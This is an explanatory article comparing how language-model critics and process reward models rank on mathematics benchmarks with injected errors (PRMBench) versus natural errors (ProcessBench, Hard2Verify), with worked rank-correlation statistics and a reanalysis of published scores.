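# Do critic rankings on injected errors predict performance on natural errors?

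## How are critics tested on injected and on natural errors?

A critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a proof, a program or an essay, and reports whether it is wrong, and where. Researchers often test critics on mathematics because a careful reader can usually settle whether a step follows. A process reward model (PRM) does a narrower version of this job. Its developers train it on solutions with a label for every step. It then gives each step of a new solution a verdict or a number, where a high number means that the step is probably correct. Any general chat model can also serve as a critic when prompted, and it can explain its verdict in words, whereas a PRM normally returns only the scores. Researchers rank both kinds of model together because they compete for the same uses.

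Much of the recent training in mathematics relies on problems with a short final answer, which a program can compare with the known one. A proof has no such answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *HARD2VERIFY* that human experts cannot audit every attempt a model makes in training, so an automatic system has to judge the individual steps. Even where an answer key exists, it can miss faulty steps. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of the solutions to the hardest Olympiad-level set.

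Developers therefore use critics and PRMs to reward good steps during training and to pick the most promising of several candidate solutions. Zheng and colleagues also stress scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check alone. In each case, the kinds of error the critic misses carry over into the result. A developer choosing among two dozen models wants to know which one misses the fewest errors without raising false alarms (reports of an error in correct work), and a benchmark lets them compare the models with little effort.

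A benchmark for critics needs work that contains errors. A natural error is one that a model or a person made while trying to do the task correctly. An injected error, also called synthetic, planted or inserted, is one that a person, a program or a model deliberately added to correct work. Developers mostly care about natural errors, since those are the ones that occur when a critic is in use. Benchmark builders still often use injected errors, for decent reasons.

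Whoever writes an error into a correct solution knows which step is wrong. With a natural error, somebody has to find the step first, and on hard problems even experts disagree about it. The injector also picks the type of error and can produce several hundred of each. Natural errors arrive in whatever mix the models happen to make, and Zheng and colleagues did not ask their annotators to sort them by type because they judged the sorting intractable. Injection can also be automated. For *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 2,995 flawed solutions with 20 types of error almost entirely by machine. One model inserted the errors, and a second, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, removed the unconvincing cases. Three volunteers reread a tenth of the data and agreed with the second model's verdicts 93.3% of the time. Li and colleagues say this automation avoids the need for extensive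 human labour, which seems fair given their numbers.

### Writing errors into correct solutions

PRMBench is about twice that size, and its construction is typical. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) started with PRM800K, a public dataset in which people had labelled the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems, and kept only solutions without a wrong step. They gave these to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a prompt that defined one type of error and asked for a plausible but flawed version. GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or alter the question. It returned the new solution, lists of the steps it had modified and the steps that were now wrong, and a short explanation, so the same model produced both the errors and the labels used to score critics.

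Song and colleagues used eight types of error, with 750 to 758 items for each:

- a redundant step
- circular reasoning
- a statement that contradicts established fact
- a step that contradicts another step
- a rule that holds in some other domain but not in this one
- a false statement in a very confident tone
- a missing condition
- a "deception", meaning a statement with a subtle alteration that still looks right

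A ninth category contains 165 correct solutions by QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and tests whether a critic accepts unfamiliar but valid solutions. Together, the nine categories contain 6,216 items with 83,456 labelled steps.

Redundant and circular steps make up about a quarter of the items, but they do not clearly count as errors. Song and colleagues note that redundant steps do not affect correctness. A critic that looks only for false mathematics would miss many of these steps, and this arguably should not count against it.

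In one published item, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States, and the question is how many dollars 1,000,000 lire are worth at that rate. The original solution's answer is $1,250. GPT-4o altered the solution by adding a final step for 10% transaction fees, which are not part of the problem, and this changed the answer to $1,375.

In another item, the correct solution replaces $x^2$ with $x + 1$, and GPT-4o's altered step begins with the words "Incorrectly substitute". A critic could catch this error from the wording alone, without checking the algebra. Such wording may well be rare, and Song and colleagues don't report how many steps contain it, but the example shows a risk that natural errors hardly carry. A writer who inserts an error deliberately can reveal in the text that the step is wrong.

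Quality control had two stages. Simple rules removed outputs with a broken structure, and then five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or the equivalent, read 10% of the items. They accepted a modification if the new solution looked like one a person could plausibly produce and was wrong in the intended way. Over 92% of these items passed, and over 98% differed in substance from the original. If the other 90% are of the same quality, up to about 450 of them contain a modification that a volunteer would have rejected. These bad items probably make a ranking less precise more than they bias it, because every critic is tested on the same ones.

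### Collecting errors that models made unprompted

ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, tests critics on natural errors. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote solutions to problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Because models split their text into paragraphs in very different ways, one of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redid the paragraph breaks so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning. The researchers then selected equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers.

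Human annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who first had to pass an examination, then marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or declared it free of error. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which five annotators could not reach such a majority, about 30% of the material. This left 3,400 solutions, of which 2,221 contain an error.

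The rule makes the labels cleaner but excludes the solutions annotators disagreed about most. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the correct grade-school solutions but on only 47.8% of the erroneous Omni-MATH ones. The errors experts disagree about are probably the subtle ones, so ProcessBench likely underrepresents hard natural errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly challenging problems, which would bias the set.

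A typical item asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model, correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then uses the identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which is missing a minus sign, and gets $\cos 28^\circ$. The correct value of $n$ is 152. The error is in a step that the solution needs, and it looks like a half-remembered identity. In the gelato problem, the error was extraneous material inserted into a finished solution. These two items illustrate how natural and injected errors can differ, but they are too few to support conclusions about the two datasets.

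The models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions date from 2024, and many of them are small. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce wanted errors from much stronger models. They collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had three frontier models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) write step-by-step proofs without web search or other tools. They removed degenerate answers and those made up of a few long, dense steps, which left 200 answers with 1,860 steps. More than three quarters of these answers are open-ended, so a critic cannot judge them just by recalling a final answer.

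Pandit and colleagues hired 52 annotators through a data company, Turing, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator graded each answer, and three rounds of review followed. Grading took an average of 90 minutes per answer and review another 63, or a little over 500 hours for the whole set. The time required limits how large such a benchmark can get. The annotators could use software and language models as aids. They judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 answers were correct throughout.

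Errors at this level are often gaps in an argument. On a problem from the 2023 Olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step wrong because two polynomials that are equal at one point need not be identical. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open critic, accepted the step.

Pandit and colleagues chose natural errors on principle. They object that the text of PRMBench's altered solutions may differ in style and substance from what models write, and that the injected errors "may not represent naturally occurring errors in model generation". They offer no experiment to test this. Song and colleagues partly address the objection, since their volunteers had to confirm that each altered solution was one that could happen. But the volunteers judged each item separately, and a reader can find an error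 plausible even if models almost never make it. No step in the construction of PRMBench matched the mix of errors to the mix that models produce. This mismatch may not change how critics rank, since a critic that is better at catching odd errors might also be better at catching ordinary ones.

### What counts as a catch

PRMBench scores a critic's verdict on every step, ProcessBench scores only whether the critic finds the first error, and Hard2Verify does both. ProcessBench stops at the first error because later steps are hard to label. For example, if a solution computes $x = 2$ where it should have $x = 3$ and then continues with correct algebra, ProcessBench treats the correctness of the later steps as debatable. Hard2Verify labels any step that builds on an error as wrong.

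In PRMBench, the labels after the first error come from GPT-4o's own list of wrong steps. On average, the first error comes at about the eighth of 13 steps, so six or seven steps remain from there to the end, but only about two steps per solution are labelled "wrong". Some of the others are correct, because a step that is merely redundant doesn't make later steps wrong. Still, a critic that rejects every step after an error loses points on PRMBench for behaviour that Hard2Verify rewards.

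The summary scores differ too, and confusingly they share a name. The usual F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For correct steps, precision is the share of the steps a critic accepts that really are correct, and recall is the share of the correct steps that it accepts. Song and colleagues compute this F1, compute it again with the erroneous steps as the target (F1 negative), and combine the two:

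$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 \cdot \text{F1}_{\text{neg}} + w_2 \cdot \text{F1}$$

PRMBench describes the weights in its PRMScore as designed to spread the models apart. The published figures are consistent with equal weights. GPT-4o scores 46.7 and 86.9 on the two parts of the PRMScore, and its overall score of 66.8 is their simple average.

ProcessBench F1 has no precision in it. Zheng and colleagues take a critic's accuracy on erroneous solutions, $a_e$, where only the exact first wrong step counts as a hit, and its accuracy on correct solutions, $a_c$, where the only right response is that there is no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

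$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\, a_e\, a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A critic that accepts 90% of the correct solutions but locates only 30% of the errors scores 45, while a plain average would give 60. Pandit and colleagues call the same formula Balanced F1 and apply it to single steps, to whole answers (correct only if every step is) and to finding the first error.

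| | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | GPT-4o, on instruction | twelve open models, unprompted | three frontier models of 2025, unprompted |
| Average steps per solution | 13.4 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Steps after the first error | labelled one by one | ignored | wrong if they build on it |
| Main score | PRMScore | F1 of two accuracies | Balanced F1 |
| Score of a critic that accepts everything | about 46 | 0 | 0 |

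The last row follows from the definitions. Only about 16% of the steps in PRMBench are wrong, so a critic that accepts every step has an F1 of roughly 91 on the correct steps and zero on the erroneous ones. PRMScore weights the two equally, which gives 46. The same critic gets zero under the other two scores. Real models come close to accepting every step. On the redundancy items, one PRM flagged 1.2% of the erroneous steps and still received a PRMScore of 46.4.

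Some PRMs return numbers, which need a cut-off to become verdicts. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off with the best F1 on the grade-school problems. Pandit and colleagues tuned theirs on 100 of their own 200 answers, and report that the choice can change a PRM's results considerably. The prompt can also change a general model's results. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step judged wrong, instead of asking for the first error directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points on the same answers and Seed-OSS-36B lost nearly twelve. Two critics can therefore swap ranks between benchmarks, or within one, for reasons unrelated to where the errors came from.

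## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

PRMScore and ProcessBench F1 are on different scales, so comparing a critic's 67 on one with its 62 on the other means little. The critics' rankings can still be compared. Several statistics measure how closely two rankings agree, and they can give rather different values for the same data. The table below uses made-up scores for five critics, two of which tie on the injected errors.

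| Critic | Score, injected errors | Score, natural errors | Rank, injected | Rank, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 61 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 64 | 58 | 3.5 | 3 |
| D | 64 | 49 | 3.5 | 4 |
| E | 51 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

### Four measures on the same five critics

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Critics that tie share the average of the places they occupy, which is why C and D both have rank 3.5. If critic $i$ has rank $a_i$ on injected errors and $b_i$ on natural ones, then

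$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

For the table, this gives $8.5/\sqrt{9.5 \times 10} = 0.87$. Without ties, the formula reduces to $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a critic's two ranks and $n$ is the number of critics. Because the formula squares these differences, a large change in one critic's rank can lower rho sharply. If the best of five critics fell to last place and the other four kept their order, rho would be 0, even though 6 of the 10 pairs would still be in the same order.

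Kendall's tau works with pairs directly. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order and $R$ the number of reversals. $T_{inj}$ counts the pairs that tie only on injected errors, and $T_{nat}$ those that tie only on natural errors. The version that allows for ties, tau-b, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - R}{\sqrt{(C + R + T_{inj})(C + R + T_{nat})}}$$

Here A and B appear in opposite orders in the two rankings, C and D tie in one of them, and the other eight pairs agree, so tau is $7/\sqrt{10 \times 9} = 0.74$.

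Somers' D has the same numerator but treats one ranking as the predictor and the other as the outcome. With the injected-error score as the predictor, it leaves out the pairs that tie on that score:

$$D = \frac{C - R}{C + R + T_{nat}} = \frac{7}{9} = 0.78$$

With the roles switched, the denominator includes the injected tie and Somers' D falls to 0.70, so a paper that reports it needs to give the direction. The first version suits the question of whether injected errors predict natural ones, but it overrates a benchmark that barely separates the critics. If an injected-error benchmark gave A, B, C and D the same score and put only E below them, Somers' D would be a perfect 1 because all four pairs with different scores are in the right order, yet the benchmark would be useless for choosing among the top four.

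Pairwise agreement, the easiest measure to explain, is the share of pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order. The only complication is ties. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can build cheap stand-ins for expensive benchmarks. It leaves out pairs that tie on the expensive benchmark and counts a tie on the cheap one as a mistake. Under that rule, agreement in the table is 8 out of 10 pairs, or 80%. Half credit for the tie would make it 85%, and dropping the tied pair would make it 89%. Coin flips would score about 50%, so 80% is only 30 points better than chance.

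A rho and a tau from different papers are not comparable either. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected a benchmark of how well video models reproduce real physical experiments, and ranked six models before and after the corrections. For the same two rankings, rho is 0.65 and tau is 0.46. Of the 15 pairs of models, 11 kept their order.

All four measures ignore the size of the score differences. A reversal between two critics half a point apart counts the same as one between critics 20 points apart, provided the ranks are the same. Machine translation researchers had this problem when comparing automatic quality scores with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that the field's annual competition replaced Spearman's rho with Pearson's correlation in 2014 because many translation systems were nearly equal, and harmless swaps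 among them lowered rho. Pearson's correlation uses the scores, but it has a worse problem with outliers, discussed below.

### The cost of picking the wrong winner

Swapping the top two of five critics gives a rho of 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two. A developer who deploys the benchmark's top critic loses something in the first case and nothing in the second. No coefficient above separates these cases, so it makes sense to report the loss itself. If $s_m$ is the natural-error score of critic $m$, and $m^*$ is the critic with the highest injected-error score, the top-choice loss is

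$$L = \max_m s_m - s_{m^*}$$

In the invented table, A ranks first on the benchmark but B is the best critic on natural errors, so choosing A loses $66 - 61 = 5$ points. Choosing a critic at random would lose 13.2 points on average. The random baseline helps judge the size of the loss, because 5 points would be poor if all the critics were within 6 points of each other.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the 30 best coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, after adding tests that rejected many wrong solutions the original tests had accepted. The study compares weak tests with stronger ones and doesn't involve injected errors, but agreement between its rankings can be measured in the same way. It reports a rho of 0.82 between the old and new rankings (the appendix gives 0.79, and the published ranks work out to 0.83). The agent in first place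 fell to fifth. It scored 62.2% on the stronger tests, while the new leader scored 65.4%, so the top-choice loss is 3.2 points. A random pick from the 30 would have lost about 6.4 points. Choosing the old leader therefore avoids only about half of that loss, despite the high rho.

The new leader had been second on the old ranking, so someone who ran only the old top two on the stronger tests would still have found it and lost nothing. The loss for a shortlist is often more relevant than the loss for a single pick, because few developers have to choose a critic from one leaderboard alone.

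Top-choice loss depends on only two critics, so a single lucky score at the top can change it completely. It should therefore accompany a coefficient rather than replace one.

### Who is in the pool

Rho can be high even when a benchmark gives no information about which strong critic to use. Suppose the order of five strong critics on injected errors is unrelated to their order on natural errors, so that rho is exactly 0. Adding one very weak critic that comes last on both benchmarks raises rho to 0.43. Adding four more weak critics, with a rho of 0 among the five weak ones, raises it to 0.76. Pairwise agreement is then 78%, assuming half the pairs within each group agree. The high rho comes only from ranking the strong critics above the weak ones, which anyone could have done from the model names.

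The effect can be more extreme with Pearson's correlation, which also depends on how far the weak systems' scores are from the rest. Mathur and colleagues give the example of YiSi-2, an automatic score for translations, on English to German. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.92 over all 22 translation systems and -0.01 without two outliers. Using ranks limits the effect of any one outlier, because the worst system gets the same rank however low its score is, but a large group of weak models still inflates rho.

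A second leaderboard published by Yu and colleagues seems to illustrate that rho is higher when scores are more spread out. It has 29 language models that all use the same minimal agent software, and their original scores range from 74.4% down to 8.0%. Rho between their old and new ranks is 0.99. In the main list of 30, the scores span only 8.4 points and rho is about 0.83. Among that list's top ten, rho is about 0.45.

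Spread can't be the whole explanation, though, because the top ten of the second leaderboard span less than 10 points and rho among them is still 0.98. The agents in the main list differ in both software and underlying model, and stronger tests seem to affect some designs more than others. So a pool can give a high coefficient because its members differ widely in strength, or because they are built alike and the change of test affects them all in the same way. Rankings of critics often mix PRMs with general chat models, and injected errors may well affect the two kinds differently.

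For these reasons, a study should also report the correlation within the group that a user would choose from, such as open models that fit on one machine or critics within a few points of the best. This requires recomputing the ranks within that group, as Zhu and colleagues do for their subsets. Choosing the group before looking at the results is safer, because with a few dozen critics, some subset will nearly always have a misleadingly high correlation.

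Correlations computed over only a few systems are noisy. In the German to English data that Mathur and colleagues examined, BLEU, the standard automatic score for translations, correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked 2 to 5, but the correlation was -1 for those ranked 1 to 4. Mathur and colleagues suspect that the systems were too close in quality, which would make their order mostly chance. A low correlation among the best few critics may likewise mean that the benchmark ranks them poorly, or that they don't really differ in quality.

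### How little a handful of critics can establish

Five critics can be ranked in 120 orders. If the two rankings were unrelated, each order would be equally likely, so the chance of agreement at least as good as that observed can be found by counting orders. Without ties, one order gives a rho of 1 and four give 0.9 (one for each swap of neighbours), so the chance of 0.9 or better is 5 in 120. The usual two-sided test also counts the equally extreme negative values, which doubles the chance to 10 in 120, or $p = 0.083$. Only perfect agreement, with $p = 2/120 = 0.017$, is significant at the conventional 5% level. The invented table has a rho of 0.87 with one tie, and its exact two-sided $p$ is 8 in 120, or 0.067. With four critics, even perfect agreement gives $p = 0.083$.

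A small $p$ doesn't settle much anyway. It counts against the idea that the rankings are unrelated, which hardly anybody believes about two tests of mathematical error-finding. What a user needs is a range of plausible values for the true correlation. A common approximation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}}\right)$$

For nine critics and a rho of 0.833, the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.97. The injected-error benchmark could therefore be a weak guide to performance on natural errors, or nearly as good as testing on them.

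Even that interval may be optimistic. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) give a variant for Spearman's rho that replaces the 1.06 with $1 + \rho^2/2$, which lowers the bottom of the interval to about 0.26. They also warn that the method assumes normally distributed scores, which their data did not have.

Bootstrapping avoids that assumption. The analyst first decides what to draw, which is the important choice, and then draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with replacement, so that some entries appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst computes the correlation on the new dataset, repeats the process about a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

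Sampling test items while keeping the critics fixed tests whether the same critics would show a similar correlation on new items of the same kind. This suits someone choosing among existing critics. Sampling critics while keeping the items fixed tests whether other critics of the same sort would show a similar correlation on these items. Someone who wants to use an injected-error benchmark on a critic that doesn't exist yet needs to know this, but should sample both critics and items, because the future critic will also be reviewing new work.

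Deutsch and colleagues compared automatic scores for summaries with human ratings of the same texts. Those human ratings correspond to natural errors here. Benchmarks for critics use separate items for injected and natural errors, so an analyst has to sample from the two sets independently. Sampling items requires every critic's result on every item, while sampling critics requires only the published table of scores.

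To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split their summarization systems and texts into halves, computed a 95% interval on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other. Across three datasets, intervals from drawing only texts succeeded 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 76% to 81% for drawing only systems and 82% to 98% for drawing both. An ideal 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the second half's result only about 83% of the time, because that half has noise of its own, so their target of 95% is too strict. Drawing only texts still falls well short of 83%, so the choice of systems caused more of the uncertainty than the choice of texts.

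In practice this means that a larger test set only helps up to a point. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports narrower intervals from drawing texts once the automatic scores cover the whole test set instead of only the part that people had rated. Injected errors are cheap enough to allow the same thing, but more of them cannot make up for having nine critics. (How many natural errors a check needs is a separate calculation, which comes later.)

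Bootstrapping over critics also has problems when there are few of them. Drawing five critics from five with replacement gives only 3.4 different critics on average, and the repeats create ties. The bootstrap also treats critics as independent, which is doubtful when several are versions of the same base model. A bootstrap over five critics is better than no interval, but its exact endpoints are not very reliable.

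Rädsch and colleagues tested six video models, each of which had produced four complete sets of videos. They built 500 new sets by drawing each video from one of the four originals, which kept the models and test items fixed and varied only the run each video came from. Rankings under the same version of the benchmark correlated above 0.9 with each other, while rankings under different versions had an average rho of 0.70, and the intervals did not overlap. So for these six models, the change in ranking was more than run-to-run noise. The same data are very weak evidence about other models, because with six models a rho of 0.65 has an exact two-sided $p$ of about 0.18.

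## How closely do the benchmarks rank the same models?

Song and colleagues do not report how PRMBench scores relate to scores on natural errors. The only correlation in their paper is between PRMBench scores and performance on a different task, choosing among several sampled solutions. Zheng and colleagues could not compare the two benchmarks because they published ProcessBench before PRMBench existed. But nine critics appear in the main results of both papers, so readers can calculate the correlation from the published scores.

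Four of the nine models are general models prompted to act as critics: GPT-4o and o1-mini from OpenAI, and QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-Math-72B from Alibaba. The other five are PRMs. Two come from the company Skywork and two from the open project RLHFlow. The fifth is the older Math-Shepherd, whose developers labelled each training step by how often it led to the correct final answer. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. The ProcessBench F1 in the table is the average over the four subsets to its right.

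| Critic | PRMScore | ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 68.8 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 36.4 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
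| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 57.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 28.4 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 20, so rho is $1 - 120/720 = 0.83$. Tau is 0.67, because 30 of the 36 pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks and six are reversed. Matching the models by name involves some guesswork. For instance, Zheng and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the PRMBench table lists only "GPT-4o".

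### Nine critics, then five

A rho of 0.83 suggests that critic rankings on injected errors predict rankings on natural errors. The result doesn't depend on any single critic, since leaving out one at a time gives values between 0.76 and 0.88. With nine critics, though, the interval is still wide (0.36 to 0.97, by the approximation given earlier).

Much of the agreement comes from general models scoring higher than PRMs. All four general models outscore all five PRMs on ProcessBench, and they mostly do on PRMBench too. Of the 30 pairs of models that both benchmarks rank in the same order, 17 are a general model above a PRM, such as GPT-4o above Math-Shepherd. These pairs are little help to someone choosing between two PRMs.

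Critics' average score on PRMBench's redundant and circular steps has a rho of 0.87 with ProcessBench, slightly higher than the 0.83 for the full PRMScore. These steps are arguably not errors, so scores on them should be weak evidence of a critic's ability to find false mathematics. The most likely explanation for both correlations is that strong models do better than weak ones on almost any test that involves reading mathematics carefully.

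For the five PRMs alone, rho is 0.70 and tau is 0.60. If the two rankings were unrelated, rho would be at least this far from zero in 28 of the 120 possible orders, or 23% of the time. Rho also changes a lot when one PRM is removed. Removing Math-Shepherd raises it to 1.00, and removing either Skywork model lowers it to 0.40.

The top-choice loss, which is how many points a developer loses on natural errors by picking the model that leads on injected errors, also depends heavily on the pool. A developer choosing from all nine models by PRMBench score would pick o1-mini and lose nothing, since o1-mini is also far ahead on ProcessBench. A developer limited to the seven open models would pick Skywork-PRM-7B, which scores 42.1 on ProcessBench, and lose 29.4 points relative to QwQ, the best of the seven at 71.5. Picking one of the seven at random would lose 31.2 points on average, so using PRMBench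 saves only 1.8 points here, even though rho for the seven is 0.71. Testing PRMBench's top two open models on natural errors would avoid the loss, because QwQ ranks second.

### Two scores for one Skywork model

The figures above use a PRMScore of 65.1 for Skywork-PRM-7B, from the main results of the PRMBench paper. A smaller table in the same paper, which compares accuracy on correct and wrong steps, lists 36.2 for this model. The two scores differ by 29 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst of the nine critics.

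Skywork-PRM-7B's PRMScore of 36.2 isn't a misprint, since the evaluation did at some point produce verdicts this bad. According to the smaller table, the model accepted only 30.1% of the correct steps and flagged 79.7% of the wrong ones. With about 16% of steps wrong and equal weights on the two halves of the score, those accuracies give a PRMScore of about 37.

The leaderboard on the PRMBench website helps explain where the number came from. It gives the 7B model 36.2 and the 1.5B model 31.7, which puts both at the bottom, below Math-Shepherd. The paper's main table gives the 1.5B model 61.1, so both models' scores changed. The score for ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, also differs slightly. It is 60.0 on the leaderboard and in the paper's smaller table, but 60.1 in the main table. Song and colleagues evidently recomputed the main results but did not update the smaller table.

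The main text of the paper doesn't mention a correction or a reason for one. An obvious possible cause is the cut-off that turns the Skywork models' numbers into verdicts. A looser cut-off that wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps instead of 70%, and caught 30% of errors instead of 80%, would raise the PRMScore to about 65. A bug in how the first evaluation read the models' output could have had the same effect, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

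The choice of scores matters enormously for the five PRMs and only moderately for the nine critics.

| PRMScores for Skywork 7B and 1.5B | Rho, five PRMs | Rho, nine critics |
|---|---|---|
| 65.1 and 61.1 (main table) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 36.2 and 61.1 (mixed) | −0.30 | 0.73 |
| 36.2 and 31.7 (leaderboard) | −0.80 | 0.68 |

None of the three correlations for the five PRMs differs significantly from zero, so the data don't establish whether PRMBench ranks them in a similar or opposite order to ProcessBench. The apparent ranking also depends on which PRMBench numbers are used. With the leaderboard numbers, PRMBench ranks the PRMs in almost the reverse order, and its top PRM, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, scores 13.7 points below the best of the five on ProcessBench. A PRM picked at random would score 9.1 points below the best on average. With the main table's numbers, the top PRM is Skywork-PRM-7B,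 which is also the best of the five on ProcessBench.

One reason to trust the 65.1 for Skywork-PRM-7B is that it comes from the main table, which appears to be the later computation. The higher figure is also supported by the model's scores of 67.4 and 64.3 on the biology and chemistry versions of PRMBench, which Song and colleagues built with a similar method. The case for the 1.5B model's revised score of 61.1 is weaker, because it gets only 47.3 and 48.1 on those versions. Although 65.1 fits ProcessBench better, choosing it for that reason would build the agreement into the correlation that is supposed to test it.

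### How well natural errors predict natural errors

Two sets of natural errors can also rank the same critics differently, so even a perfect proxy would not reach a rho of 1 here. ProcessBench allows a direct check because its four subsets contain natural errors on problems of different difficulty. Rho between GSM8K (grade school) and OlympiadBench is 0.83 for the nine critics but only 0.20 for the five PRMs. For the nine critics, rho between PRMBench and ProcessBench as a whole is also 0.83.

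The table below gives the other combinations. It leaves out Omni-MATH, which ranks all nine critics in the same order as OlympiadBench.

| Rankings compared | Nine critics | Five PRMs | Nine without Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench and GSM8K | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PRMBench and MATH | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| PRMBench and OlympiadBench | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K and MATH | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
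| GSM8K and OlympiadBench | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| MATH and OlympiadBench | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The comparison between PRMBench and the MATH subset is the fairest because both use problems from MATH, which keeps the type of problem roughly constant. Critic rankings on PRMBench's injected errors and the MATH subset's natural errors correlate with a rho of 0.92. Rankings on natural errors in MATH problems and in Olympiad problems have a lower rho, 0.80. Taken at face value, the difficulty of the problems changes the ranking more than whether the errors are injected or natural. A developer who needs a critic for Olympiad proofs would then do better to consider the source of a benchmark's problems before the origin of its errors.

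That conclusion depends heavily on Math-Shepherd, which ranks last of the nine critics on both PRMBench and MATH but fifth on OlympiadBench. It ranks higher there because its F1 falls only from 29.5 to 24.8, while the Skywork and RLHFlow models lose far more and drop below it. Without Math-Shepherd (last column of the table), the natural subsets agree almost perfectly with each other, at 0.95 or above, and PRMBench agrees with them less well, at 0.81 to 0.90. Injected errors therefore look about as good a predictor as natural errors from another source when Math-Shepherd is included, but somewhat worse when it is excluded. Nine critics are too few to tell which result is right.

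PRMBench and ProcessBench as a whole rank six pairs of models in opposite orders. On PRMBench, GPT-4o and Skywork-PRM-7B rank above QwQ, and Skywork-PRM-1.5B ranks above Qwen2.5-Math-72B, but these three pairs are reversed on all four of ProcessBench's natural-error subsets. Problem difficulty can't easily explain these reversals, because they appear at every level of difficulty. The other three reversals are absent from the MATH subset, so they may well have nothing to do with injection.

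The four ProcessBench subsets also share a prompt, a scoring formula and a group of annotators, and PRMBench shares none of these with them. The baseline is therefore probably higher than the agreement between two natural-error benchmarks from different teams would be. However, Zheng and colleagues tuned the cut-off for the two Skywork PRMs on GSM8K, which raises their scores on that subset and may lower the baseline for PRMs.

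The full ProcessBench table, with 25 models, gives a steadier estimate. Between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, rho is 0.88 for all 25 models, 0.95 for the 19 general models, and 0.43 for the six PRMs (the sixth is one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels). The general models range from nearly useless to excellent, which inflates their rho. Still, the contrast fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that PRMs lost more accuracy than prompted models as the problems got harder. PRM rankings should therefore be expected to be unstable even when both benchmarks use natural errors, so a low correlation for PRMs is, on its own, poor evidence against injected errors.

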